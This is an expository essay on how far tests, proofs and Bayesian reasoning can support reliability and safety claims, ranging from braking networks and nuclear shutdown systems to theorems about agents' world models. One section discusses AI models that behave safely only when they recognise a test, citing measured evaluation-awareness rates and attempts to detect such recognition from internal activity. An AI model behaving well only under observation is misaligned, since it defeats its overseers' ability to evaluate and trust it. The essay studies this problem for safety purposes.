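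*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires developers who use test results to support a reliability claim to have tested the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give good grounds for such a requirement in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one might be. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Retraining can change every weight in a network at once, so it is hard to argue that the change was small.

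*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) studies how old evidence misleads AI agents. In its example, an agent is helping a woman named Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The agent still has the record in its notes, and the record is still true of the earlier draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one.

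They propose that each step should carry a record of its evidence, including its subject and when it was obtained, so that a safeguard can block steps whose evidence is out of date. They also prove that if a safeguard can't distinguish a situation where it should allow a step from one where it shouldn't, it must block the step in both to avoid ever allowing a wrong one. For example, a safeguard that can't detect whether Oma has replaced her photograph must require a new check every time.

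The same applies to a theorem that has premise A as a hypothesis. The proof remains valid after the engineers retrain the network, but the trials are evidence about the old network, which is no longer in the car. Retraining is easy to detect because it changes the digital fingerprint of the network file. Checking the fingerprint would not detect changes on the road, such as new junctions, electric scooters or a hard winter, which could also make the trials unrepresentative.

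Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could use tests in one environment to predict how reliable a program would be in another. Conformal prediction has mathematical guarantees, but it also fails when the environment changes. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) still lists changed operating conditions as a major challenge. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer a partial solution in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Assessors can use the old results to some extent if they can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related, for instance that the new environment is less demanding. But it may be hard to tell which environments are less demanding for a network that nobody understands. An empty road with a low sun, for example, might be harder for it than a busy street under cloud.

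### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even if the tests are perfectly representative and nothing changes, there is a limit to what they can establish. Littlewood and Strigini derive the rule mentioned earlier, that after n hours without failing, a system has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing.

They assume that the system fails at some constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). If the assessors start by treating every rate as equally likely, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

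∫ e^(−λ(n + t)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λn) dλ = n / (n + t),

where both integrals run over all rates from 0 upwards. When t equals n, this is one half. For a 90% chance of surviving t hours, n has to be 9t. A system that has passed 1,000 hours of tests has only about a one in a million chance of surviving a billion more. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would take a billion hours of testing, which is where the figure of 115,000 years comes from.

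Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less and less over time. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time at the 40th failure was about 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to about 70. Testers find and remove the faults that often cause failures early on, so the remaining faults are those that rarely do. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

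The same problem arises for self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the target might be one fatal accident in 10 billion miles. By the Rule of Three, 95% confidence in that rate would require about 30 billion miles without a fatal accident. When they wrote, Waymo's cars had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, which is much closer to the requirement. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that once simulation makes it easy to run many tests, the main question is whether the simulator and the program that marks the results are trustworthy.

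### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers who know something about a system in advance need fewer tests, as the aircraft example showed. But Bayes' rule requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors specify only the part of the prior they can justify and assume the worst about the rest.

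Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply this to programs that may have no faults at all. Suppose the engineers are 50% sure that the car's conventional braking program is fault-free, and have no idea how often it fails if it isn't. They test it n times without a failure. If a faulty version would fail with probability q each time, the chance that the program passes another n trials is

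(0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)^(2n)) / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)^n).

The worst case is a fault rare enough to have escaped the tests but common enough to appear later. A large q is less of a concern because the tests would probably have revealed the fault. If a faulty program failed half the time, ten successes in a row would leave the engineers 99.9% sure that they had a fault-free one. A fault with a very small q would do almost no harm because it would almost never appear. For n = 3,000, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 3,400 uses. Even then, the formula gives the engineers about 83% confidence that the next 3,000 uses will be free of failures, compared with 50% without the test results. If they had started out 90% sure that the program was fault-free, the figure would be 97%.

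Confidence that a program will keep running without failure declines over longer periods, but it never falls below the initial 50% or 90% confidence that the program has no faults, because a fault-free program never fails.

Zhao and colleagues' version suits a neural network better, because a network is expected to make some mistakes. It starts from a degree of confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Suppose the braking engineers can justify 50% confidence that their network misses at most 1 obstacle in 10,000. In the worst case, the miss rate is then either exactly 1 in 10,000 or just over the 1 in 1,000 that premise A allows. The probability of 3,000 trials without a miss is about 74% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one, so such a run raises the engineers' credence in premise A to at least 94%. If they can justify only 10% initial confidence, their credence in premise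 A rises to at least 62%.

These figures make the original 95% look less secure. The uniform prior gives an initial probability of only 0.01% to miss rates of at most 1 in 10,000. An assessor who could justify nothing beyond that 0.01% could guarantee a final credence of only about 0.15%. The uniform prior leads to 95% because it initially puts most of the probability on networks with high miss rates, which a handful of trials can rule out. A prior that is very pessimistic about the network can therefore still lead to an optimistic conclusion. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* warns against using the uniform and Jeffreys priors for systems that rarely fail, because they add unjustified assumptions.

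### A guard that may be perfect

Prior confidence in one component can also make up for a lack of it in another. Littlewood and Rushby's work on this grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station had two systems that could each shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim they were all correct, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The other used hard-wired circuits simple enough that someone might plausibly have claimed its design had no faults.

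In the braking example, the network is the complicated system and the radar guard is the simple one. Suppose the network misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the guard is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect guard fails whenever the network does. The two then fail together only if the network misses an obstacle and the guard is imperfect. Whether the guard is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it is no more likely to be imperfect when the network misses an obstacle. The engineers can therefore multiply the probabilities, which gives 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000.

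They couldn't do this with two ordinary detectors. An obstacle that one detector misses is probably hard to see, so the other is more likely to miss it too.

The 1 in 100,000 figure is an average over two possibilities, a 99% chance that the guard always works and a 1% chance that the car is no safer than the network alone. The calculation leaves out mistakes that affect both components, such as a misunderstanding of what they were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby suggest allowing another 1 in 100,000 for these, which doubles the total.

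Their example of such a mistake is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005. The tanks supplying those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate monitor could have warned the crew, but the warning system used that monitor only when both main fuel computers were classed as failed, and they weren't. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a fuel computer was working properly, and this one mistake disabled both the pumping and the warning.

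### Whether a proof can supply the prior confidence

Littlewood and Rushby accept a machine-checked proof as strong evidence that a guard is perfect, but they don't equate proof with perfection, because the specification might be wrong. To turn a proof into a probability, one would want to know how often programs with proofs have failed. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting this information. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment to test the theory that links software standards to confidence in fault-free software. Without such data, a good history supports only modest claims. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, and the assessors began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is 11/12.

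How much prior confidence a proof can give about a network depends on the property. The proof about the car in the crosswind gives excellent prior confidence that its network has the property in the theorem. No proof can do the same for the obstacle detector, because "obstacle" has no formal definition, and the detector is almost certainly imperfect anyway. A proof that small brightness changes don't affect the label on certain photographs is some evidence of quality, but nobody knows how to convert it into 50% confidence in a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

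Zhao and colleagues therefore draw prior confidence from the parts of a self-driving car that don't rely on machine learning, such as a simple system that brings it to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods, which justifies some confidence in the car as a whole but doesn't support premise A.

### A trilemma for verification

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that the obstacle to proof is permanent. According to this argument, no method of verifying that AI systems are aligned can have all of these properties:

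- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one.
- Tractability: its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.

Agarwal illustrates the limits of testing with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests on other inputs can't distinguish them. Any finite number of tests leaves gaps between the tested inputs where two such systems could differ.

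This is correct about testing, but Agarwal presents it as a limit on all verification. Under Agarwal's own definition, the verifier receives the system itself, which includes θ. It can therefore just check whether θ is at most 0.05, and that method is sound, complete and very fast. The proof works only if the verifier has to run the system on inputs and may not look at its weights, which Marabou and similar programs do.

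The other part of the argument does cover them. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. But this result concerns the hardest networks, and a verifier can still be fast on a particular one. Agarwal also claims that the limit on testing would remain even if P = NP. That seems wrong for these networks, since a fast method could then settle the question from the weights without testing.

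Both parts assume that alignment depends on how a system behaves across all possible inputs. Premise A is only about how often the network fails, and random tests can support a claim about frequency without covering every case. Agarwal accepts such statistical assurance as a way out of the trilemma, although it means sometimes certifying a bad system.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. People believe it largely because nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem despite decades of searching. In October 2026, a stronger hypothesis with the same kind of support turned out to be false.

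3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Better methods reduce the work, but it still grows exponentially, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is that this is true of every possible method. Computer scientists have used this hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, as a premise for more than two decades. In 2015, for example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that if the stronger version is true, no algorithm can be much faster than the standard one at counting the edits needed to turn one long text into another.

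Then OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). This also refuted the strong version. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof in Lean and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human help.

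Backurs and Indyk's proof is still valid, and their conclusion about comparing texts may be true. But the premise is false, so the proof no longer gives anyone a reason to believe the conclusion. Many other results that relied on the premise lost their support at the same time. P ≠ NP is a weaker claim and has not been refuted, though people might reasonably be a little less sure of it than before.

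In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the measured claim was that many able people had looked for a faster algorithm and not found one, while the useful claim was that none existed. The algorithms people had tried were a sample of the kind people tend to think of, not a random sample of all possible algorithms. Their failed attempts stopped being a good guide to whether a faster algorithm existed when something other than people joined the search.

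Premise A is less fragile than the hypothesis in one respect, because it allows for some misses. The hypothesis ruled out every fast algorithm, so a single counterexample was enough to refute it. If the engineers ran another 3,000 trials and the network missed one obstacle, their credence in premise A, starting from the uniform prior, would still rise from 95% to about 98%.

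## Whether the tests already take the conclusion for granted

Suppose an AI system passes a company's long series of safety tests, and the company infers that the system behaves safely everywhere. If the system is safe everywhere, it can't be one that behaves safely only in tests, so the company announces that its tests have ruled out that possibility too.

The inference is valid, but the announcement is absurd, because a system that behaved safely only in tests would also have passed them. Some epistemologists think arguments like this are covertly circular, because the evidence supports the premise only for people who already have reason to accept the conclusion. Such arguments, like the one about the identical twins, are cases of transmission failure.

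### Twins, zebras and disguised mules

Wright begins by observing that evidence rarely supports a claim on its own. A large brown bird of prey on a fence post may well be a golden eagle in the north-western Highlands of Scotland, but on Welsh farmland it is more likely a buzzard. The sighting therefore supports different conclusions depending on what the birdwatcher already knows.

This is usually harmless, but it is a problem when the evidence supports the premise only with background information that itself follows from the premise. In the twins case, a girl's looks support "this is Jessica" only for someone who already has a reason to think she isn't Jocelyn. "This is not Jocelyn" follows from "this is Jessica", but that inference can't provide the reason, because the person needed it before her looks could support "this is Jessica".

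The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a more famous example. A visitor to a zoo sees striped animals in a pen and concludes that they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules skilfully disguised as zebras. But the visitor has only glanced at them, and such mules would look the same.

Dretske took this to be a failure of closure. He held that the visitor can be justified in believing that the animals are zebras without being justified in believing that they aren't disguised mules. Wright replies that nobody thinking clearly could hold this position, because the visitor would have to say that looking gave them a good reason to believe the animals were zebras, while admitting that, for all anyone knew, looking was no way to find out. He thinks closure holds but transmission fails, since the visitor may have justification for both claims, but the justification for ruling out disguised mules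 comes from something other than how the animals look.

Marc Alspector-Kelly gives another diagnosis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He compares the zebra argument to asking an informant whether he is sincere, when a liar would also say yes. Similarly, anyone who looks into the pen, sees what seem to be zebras and deduces that they aren't disguised mules would reach the same conclusion if they were disguised mules. The company's tests have the same defect, since they would lead to the same conclusion even if it were false.

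### The calculation for a network

Suppose some engineers think that a network must be safe everywhere, openly faulty, or safe only in tests. The table gives invented numbers for their credences before and after the network passes one test.

| Kind of network | Credence before | Chance of passing | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe everywhere | 70% | 100% | 90.3% |
| Openly faulty | 25% | 10% | 3.2% |
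| Safe only in tests | 5% | 100% | 6.5% |

The overall chance of a pass is 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.775. Dividing each kind's contribution by this total gives the last column. The credence that the network is safe everywhere becomes 0.70/0.775, or 90.3%.

The test has raised the engineers' credence in the premise from 70% to 90.3%, but it has lowered their credence in the conclusion, that the network is not safe only in tests, from 95% to about 93.5%.

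A pass sharply lowers credence in the openly faulty kind and raises credence in the other two. Those two kinds always pass, so their credences stay in the original ratio of 14 to 1 however many tests are passed. As passes accumulate, credence in the openly faulty kind approaches zero, and credence in both the premise and the conclusion approaches 14/15, or 93.3%. Credence in the premise can never exceed that figure, and credence in the conclusion never returns to 95%.

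None of this violates closure or the rule for adding doubts. The conclusion is still at least as probable as the premise, as it has to be. But the engineers had their reason for believing the conclusion before the test, and the test slightly weakened that reason.

The same test does support other consequences of the same premise, such as the claim that the network will behave safely the next time someone uses it. If an openly faulty network behaves safely in use 10% of the time and one that is safe only in tests never does, passing the test raises the credence in that claim from 72.5% to 90.6%. The tests are therefore evidence about real use, but they can't provide reassurance that the network isn't fooling the testers.

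### Support that consequences do not inherit

The result doesn't depend on the numbers. For any hypothesis H and any evidence E, Bayes' rule can be written as

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

If E is more likely given H than overall, the fraction is greater than 1, so E raises the probability of H and lowers the probability of "not H". This holds even if "not H" follows from another claim that E strongly supports. When H guarantees E, as the disguise guarantees the look of a zebra, P(E | H) is 1, and E raises the probability of H unless H was impossible or E was certain to begin with.

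Fallible evidence for a premise always fails in this way to support at least one of the premise's consequences. Let H be "the evidence turned up, but the premise is false". The premise implies that H is false, but the evidence makes H more likely, because H guarantees the evidence. When Ted's phone shows −30°C, it becomes slightly more likely that the phone shows −30°C and is wrong, since a minute earlier it might have shown anything. This is a problem only when people want to establish that the evidence isn't misleading, so it is no reason to give up weather apps.

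The Ace of Hearts example is the same kind of case, because learning that the card is an ace doesn't support the consequence that it is red. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend detecting such cases with measures of evidential weight. One such measure, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's code-breaking in the Second World War, is the logarithm of P(E | C) / P(E | not C), where E is the evidence and C is the claim. It is positive when the evidence favours the claim and negative when it counts against it.

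| Evidence | Claim | Ratio | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card is an ace | It is the Ace of Hearts | 17 | 1.23 |
| The card is an ace | It is red | 1 | 0 |
| The network passes | It is safe everywhere | 4 | 0.60 |
| The network passes | It is not safe only in tests | 0.76 | −0.12 |

An engineer who calculated the weight only for the premise would see strong support and might assume that it carried over to everything the premise implies. The engineer would discover the mistake by calculating the weight separately for the conclusion.

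The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Formalizations of the Information-Dependence Template* discusses several attempts to express Wright's diagnosis in terms of probability. In Jake Chandler's version, evidence justifies a claim if it raises the claim's probability and takes it above some threshold, say 90%. Suppose that a test justifies the premise in this sense but does not raise the probability of the conclusion. The conclusion must then have been above 90% before the test, because

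P(conclusion) ≥ P(conclusion | test) ≥ P(premise | test) > 90%.

This agrees with Wright. A test that doesn't support the conclusion can justify the premise only for people who were already confident of the conclusion. An engineer might start with 55% credence that the network is safe everywhere, 20% that it is safe only in tests, and 25% that it is openly faulty. However many tests the network passes, the engineer's credence in the premise can never rise above 73.3%.

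A fall in credence is not always a sign of transmission failure, though. In *When warrant transmits and when it doesn't*, Moretti and Piazza imagine someone who believes that Andrea won't spend her holiday in Mexico because they have read her obituary. This person then meets Andrea in town, and she says that she isn't leaving Europe this year. They may now be less sure that she won't go to Mexico than when they thought she was dead, but their justification comes from what she said, since meeting her destroyed the old one. Passing a test doesn't replace the engineers' reasons in this way. Whatever made them 95% sure that the network wasn't safe only in tests is still their only reason for thinking so.

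### Whether evidence needs support in advance

The philosopher James Pryor denies that evidence always needs this kind of prior support. His main concern is perception. The usual example is an argument by G. E. Moore, who claimed to prove that a material world exists by pointing out that he had a hand. Wright thinks that Moore's argument fails to transmit, because an experience of a hand is evidence of a hand only for someone already entitled to believe in material things.

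According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pryor thinks the experience justifies the belief immediately, without people first needing a reason to think they aren't hallucinating. They lose the justification if they get evidence that a hallucination is at least as likely as not. On this view, Moore's argument transmits justification, but it is useless against sceptics, who distrust the experience from the start.

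Roger White's 2006 objection uses essentially the calculation above. A brain in a vat fed the hallucination of a hand would have the same experience, so having the experience makes that hypothesis more probable and can't also be evidence against it. Several philosophers have replied to White, and the dispute about perception continues.

Pryor's view gives less support to beliefs about networks than to the belief that one has hands. He argues that people can take their experiences at face value, but engineers have to interpret test results using a theory of what the tests measure. His view also allows strong enough evidence about a deceptive alternative to defeat the justification, and researchers have been collecting evidence about whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them.

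Another reply distinguishes justifying a claim from resolving doubt about it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the zebra argument, a boy asks his father, Bobby, how he knows that the animal isn't a cleverly disguised mule. Bobby answers that it is a zebra, and zebras aren't mules. This won't resolve the boy's doubt, but perhaps it still justifies Bobby in believing the conclusion. The company could likewise say that its argument justifies its own belief, even if it doesn't satisfy a suspicious regulator.

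The distinction is sound, but it doesn't help the company. It applies to arguments that support their conclusion but are presented to a hostile audience. In the network calculation, the conclusion became less probable even for engineers who started out 95% sure of it and didn't dispute the tests. The same would happen for anyone who gave the deceptive alternative a probability above zero but below 100%.

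A more radical reply is that people who know a premise can use the premise itself as evidence, and not just whatever originally supported it. If Moore knows that he has a hand, he can reason from that fact to the existence of a material world, since he couldn't have a hand without one. McBride, in *Evidence and Transmission Failure*, attributes views of this kind to Timothy Williamson, John Hawthorne and Nicholas Silins, who doubt that transmission ever really fails on the right account of evidence. McBride argues that it could still fail on their accounts.

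This reply would be dangerous for the engineers because they would have to treat "the network is safe everywhere" as known when their credence in it is only 90.3%. Their credence that the network isn't one that is safe in tests but unsafe elsewhere would then rise from 93.5% to 100%, although they had learned nothing new. Williamson and the others could fairly answer that the engineers don't know the premise at 90.3%. But then their account doesn't help people whose premises are only probable, including everyone who relies on tests.

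### The cost of a disguise

Most zoo visitors seem to know that they aren't looking at disguised mules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Pritchard explains this by saying that they have evidence beyond how the animals look. Disguising mules would take a lot of time and money, bring the zoo no comparable benefit, and be fairly easy to expose. This is a good reason to dismiss the possibility, but it is independent of the zebra argument. Pritchard's point therefore explains how visitors know the conclusion without showing that the argument transmits any justification to it.

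The engineers' 95% needs a similar explanation, and the strength of that explanation depends on whether anything would produce good behaviour only during tests. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software in its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. The software cost little compared with its benefit to the company. Researchers at West Virginia University had already measured the emissions of two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads and found them many times the legal limit.

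Tests of a trained network can mislead engineers without anyone intending to deceive them. Training rewards good behaviour in the situations it includes, so a network that learned to behave well only in situations of that sort would get the same rewards as one that behaves well everywhere. Kutasov and colleagues found a mild example, with no suggestion that the models were hiding anything: training on near-copies of a test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The argument from cost, which is convincing about mules, is therefore much weaker here. Engineers need some other reason to think that a network can't tell a test from real use, or that it wouldn't behave differently if it could.

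### How often models recognise tests

Researchers have now measured how well language models recognize tests, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) includes several of the results. Work from 2025 found that the most advanced models, when asked, could classify transcripts as tests or real use well above chance. The UK AI Security Institute later compared two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When testers asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, the older version identified 12.5% of the tests and the newer one 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

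Developers usually measure whether a model recognizes tests by searching its written reasoning for mentions of being tested. That measure would have made the newer version look less aware of being tested, although it was much better at identifying tests. Asking the model afterwards is also imperfect, because the question may prompt it to notice something it hadn't considered at the time.

Researchers have therefore tried to detect this recognition directly from the network's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. This shows that the activity contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but the model may not use it.

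Donnelly and colleagues tested such methods on a model whose recognition they could identify independently in each conversation. None of the three families of methods they tried reliably detected unspoken recognition. They consider this an easy case because the model was responding to obvious cues.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. In some of the experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, changing a model's apparent belief about being tested changed how safely it behaved, though the size and direction of the effect differed between models. In others, the effect was small or absent. The measurements are therefore weak evidence about whether 5% is a reasonable credence for "safe only in tests". They are more relevant to another number in the calculation, the 100% chance that such a network passes.

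If that chance is lower, tests become useful again. In the example, the other two kinds of network, taken together, have a 76.3% chance of passing, so a pass counts against "safe only in tests" whenever a network of that kind would pass less often than that. Suppose such a network recognised 45.5% of tests and misbehaved in all the others. One pass would then raise the engineers' confidence that they didn't have one from 95% to 97%, and ten independent passes would leave hardly any doubt.

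This is encouraging, but it assumes that the network misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test. A network that misbehaved only when it saw clear signs of real use, or only on rare occasions, would pass nearly every test, including those it couldn't identify. The engineers need to know how often such a network would mistake a test for a real opportunity to misbehave, and none of these recognition rates measures that.

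### Anthropic's risk report

The problem has already come up in a real safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what the developers intend. The argument relies on the models' behaviour in tests, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the particular training that these models received. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

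This is the right kind of argument, because its support is meant to come from outside the tests. But that support may not be fully independent. For instance, if Anthropic judged its earlier models safe by similar tests, experience with those models would share some of the same weakness.

In October the outside evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

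If the company's methods would probably have produced a finding of low risk whether the risk was low or high, the ratio in Good's measure is close to 1 and the finding in such a report has almost no weight. Anthropic also claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is closer to Pritchard's point about mules, because it concerns what the models can do, not how they behave when someone is checking. Such a claim gives less reassurance as models become more capable, even if they keep passing the same tests.

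### What could serve as the passport

The twins argument does transmit justification when the evidence is the girl's passport. The passport is evidence that she is Jessica even for someone with no prior reason to rule out Jocelyn, because Jocelyn would normally carry a different one. Evidence about a network has to meet the same standard, which means that a network that was safe only in tests should be unlikely to produce it.

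Each further pass would add little support for the premise. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence raises the probability of a claim most when it is unlikely given the first piece alone but likely given both the first piece and the claim. After one pass in the example, the engineers should expect another with 97% probability, so a second pass can multiply their credence in the premise by at most 1.03.

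Records of ordinary use can provide better evidence, as they did with Volkswagen. Suppose that, after the first test, the engineers watch the network in real use for a month and see nothing dangerous. Suppose also that a network that was safe only in tests would have had an 80% chance of doing something visibly dangerous in that time, and an openly faulty one a 90% chance. Credence that the network is safe everywhere then rises from 90.3% to 98.2%, and credence that it is safe only in tests falls from 6.5% to 1.4%. However, people have to use the network before this evidence exists. The network may also behave differently when it detects the monitoring, so the records can't rule out that it is safe only when observed.

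A proof from a network's weights would be the best evidence that it has a property in real use as well as in tests. The proof about the car in the crosswind covers every pair of sensor readings within its limits, so it rules out a controller that has the required property only in tests. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large language model, or even write down the property to prove. Interpretability could in principle provide weaker evidence of the same kind, by finding out whether a network's internal activity distinguishes tests from real use and whether the distinction affects what it does. Donnelly and colleagues' results suggest that the methods they tried aren't good enough for this yet.

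The braking engineers' position is easier. Their obstacle detector applies a fixed formula to each picture. If they test it on pictures drawn at random from real journeys, nothing distinguishes a test picture from any other, so a detector that works only in tests isn't a serious possibility. It becomes one if they ran all 3,000 trials on a closed track with dummies for pedestrians, because a detector that had learned to recognise dummies would have passed every trial. The perfect record would make such a detector more probable, so the engineers would need separate evidence for premise C, such as trials with real pedestrians on public roads.

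## Theorems about agents whose premises are measured behaviour

An agent chooses actions to reach goals, and people who worry about capable AI agents want to know what these agents are like inside. Reading this from the weights is still very hard, so some researchers try to prove it from behaviour. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes an ambitious target set by the researcher John Wentworth, which is to prove that any system that steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Nobody had proved this when the post appeared. Existing theorems are more modest and start from premises about how well or how consistently an agent behaves.

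### A world model from good performance

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a world model. A world model here is a list of transition probabilities, one for each combination of a state, an action and a next state. One entry might be the probability that a sticking door opens when a robot pushes it. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random.

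A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. The premise is that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. The conclusion is that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

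|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the door opens half the time, the agent handles goals of depth 101, and δ is 0.1. The error is then at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate lies between 0.425 and 0.575.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the door falls on the robot once in 1,000 pushes, the same calculation allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could satisfy the premise while treating the accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such agents need not learn low-probability transitions, which is a problem for safety because those transitions are often the ones that matter.

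The proof uses a series of bets. In each one, the robot must push the door 50 times, which makes a goal of depth 101. It first presses a left-hand button to bet that the door will open at most k times, or a right-hand button to bet that it will open more than k times. A sensible robot chooses "more than" when k is 0 and "at most" when k is 50. It switches at some value of k in between, and that value divided by 50 is the estimate of P.

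For a door that opens half the time, the chance of at most 24 openings is 44.4%, and the chance of more than 24 is 55.6%. Choosing "at most 24" would give the robot only 80% of the best possible chance, which δ = 0.1 doesn't allow. It must therefore choose "more than 24" and, by the same reasoning, "at most 25". The estimate is 25/50, which is exact. The general bound is looser because it must hold for every value of P and δ.

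The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its choices may carry no information about the probabilities.

The theorem proves only that someone could calculate the world model from the agent's choices, which is a weak sense of "contain". A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and history would qualify, though it does no planning. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses its model. They raise a similar problem with the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must model it. In that theorem, a "model" can be a rule that takes the same action in every state.

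### Experiments with a false premise

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, then extracted a world model from each agent's choices. The table gives the average error in the extracted probabilities.

| Training steps | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
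|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the premise was false for any δ below 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked fairly well because the agents did well on average.

However, each agent had an explicit world model by design and chose its actions by planning with it. The experiments therefore show that the procedure can recover an existing model, but they don't test whether competence requires one. The design also probably explains why deeper goals hardly help with the agents trained for 500 steps. Those agents had tried each action in each state about five times on average, so their models were poor, and deeper goals only recover a poor model more precisely.

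### Whether tests can support the premise

The premise covers every goal up to a certain depth, and Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially. Testers could therefore only sample them. However, the proof uses only a few simple goals, about one for each value of k. With 50 attempts per goal, that is about 50 goals for one transition and about 100,000 for all 2,000 transitions in the experimental world. If testers had 0.1% doubt about the agent's competence at each goal, the doubts would add up to at most 5% for one transition, but for the whole model the sum would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing.

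Deeper goals make the conclusion more precise, but they also make the premise harder to satisfy. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider suboptimal agents that never choose at random and consider only the current state and the goal. They prove that for any fixed δ below 1, such an agent does worse than δ allows on some deep enough goal. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes the depth, but it means that a good record on short goals is weak evidence about long ones.

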